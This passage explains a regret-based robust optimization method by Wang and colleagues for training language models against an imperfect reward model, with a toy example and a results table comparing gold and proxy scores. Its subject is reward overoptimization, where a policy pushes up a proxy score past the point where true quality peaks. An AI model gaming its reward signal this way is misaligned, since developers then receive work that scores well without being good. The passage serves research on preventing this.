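Choosing the answer with the best worst-case reward can be too pessimistic, because that answer may be far from the best one available. Wang and colleagues therefore minimise the worst-case regret. For each prompt, they consider all rewards whose absolute differences from the estimates add up to at most δ.

Suppose three answers have estimated rewards of 3, 2 and 0, and δ is 2. The policy can divide its probability between the answers.

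| What the policy optimises | Probabilities of the three answers | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated reward | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Worst-case regret | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

A policy that guards against worst-case reward gives the two best answers equal probability, even though one has a higher estimate. A policy that guards against regret gives the answer with the higher estimate more probability. Wang and colleagues prove that if the estimates rank all answers correctly, the regret-based policy earns at least as much true reward as the one based on worst-case reward. But with a correct ranking, always choosing the top answer would earn the most.

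For language models, adding a bonus to the proxy score approximates the regret-based rule. The bonus is larger for answers with a high score and a low current probability, and δ grows as the policy drifts from the initial model. The test used a trained model with half a billion parameters. A separate reward model measured the gold score, which was averaged over five runs.

| Method | Highest gold score | Proxy score at that point |
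|---|---|---|
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO, an older standard method | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Ensemble, average minus variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, average | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case reward | 0.79 | 2.55 |

Both ensembles and guarding against low reward did worse than not guarding at all. A simpler version of the regret method, which gave the whole bonus to one answer at a time, reached only 1.17. The advantage therefore depends on the method's details as well as on the choice of regret. Some of it may also come from the bonus helping good but unlikely answers gain probability, which Shang and colleagues describe as difficult.

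To set δ well, a developer must know roughly how wrong the reward model is. Wang and colleagues got their initial value by comparing the proxy with a stronger reward model on a small sample of answers, and they also used a stronger reward model to tune the other settings. A developer without such a model would need new human judgements, both to choose these settings and to tell when the gold score had peaked.
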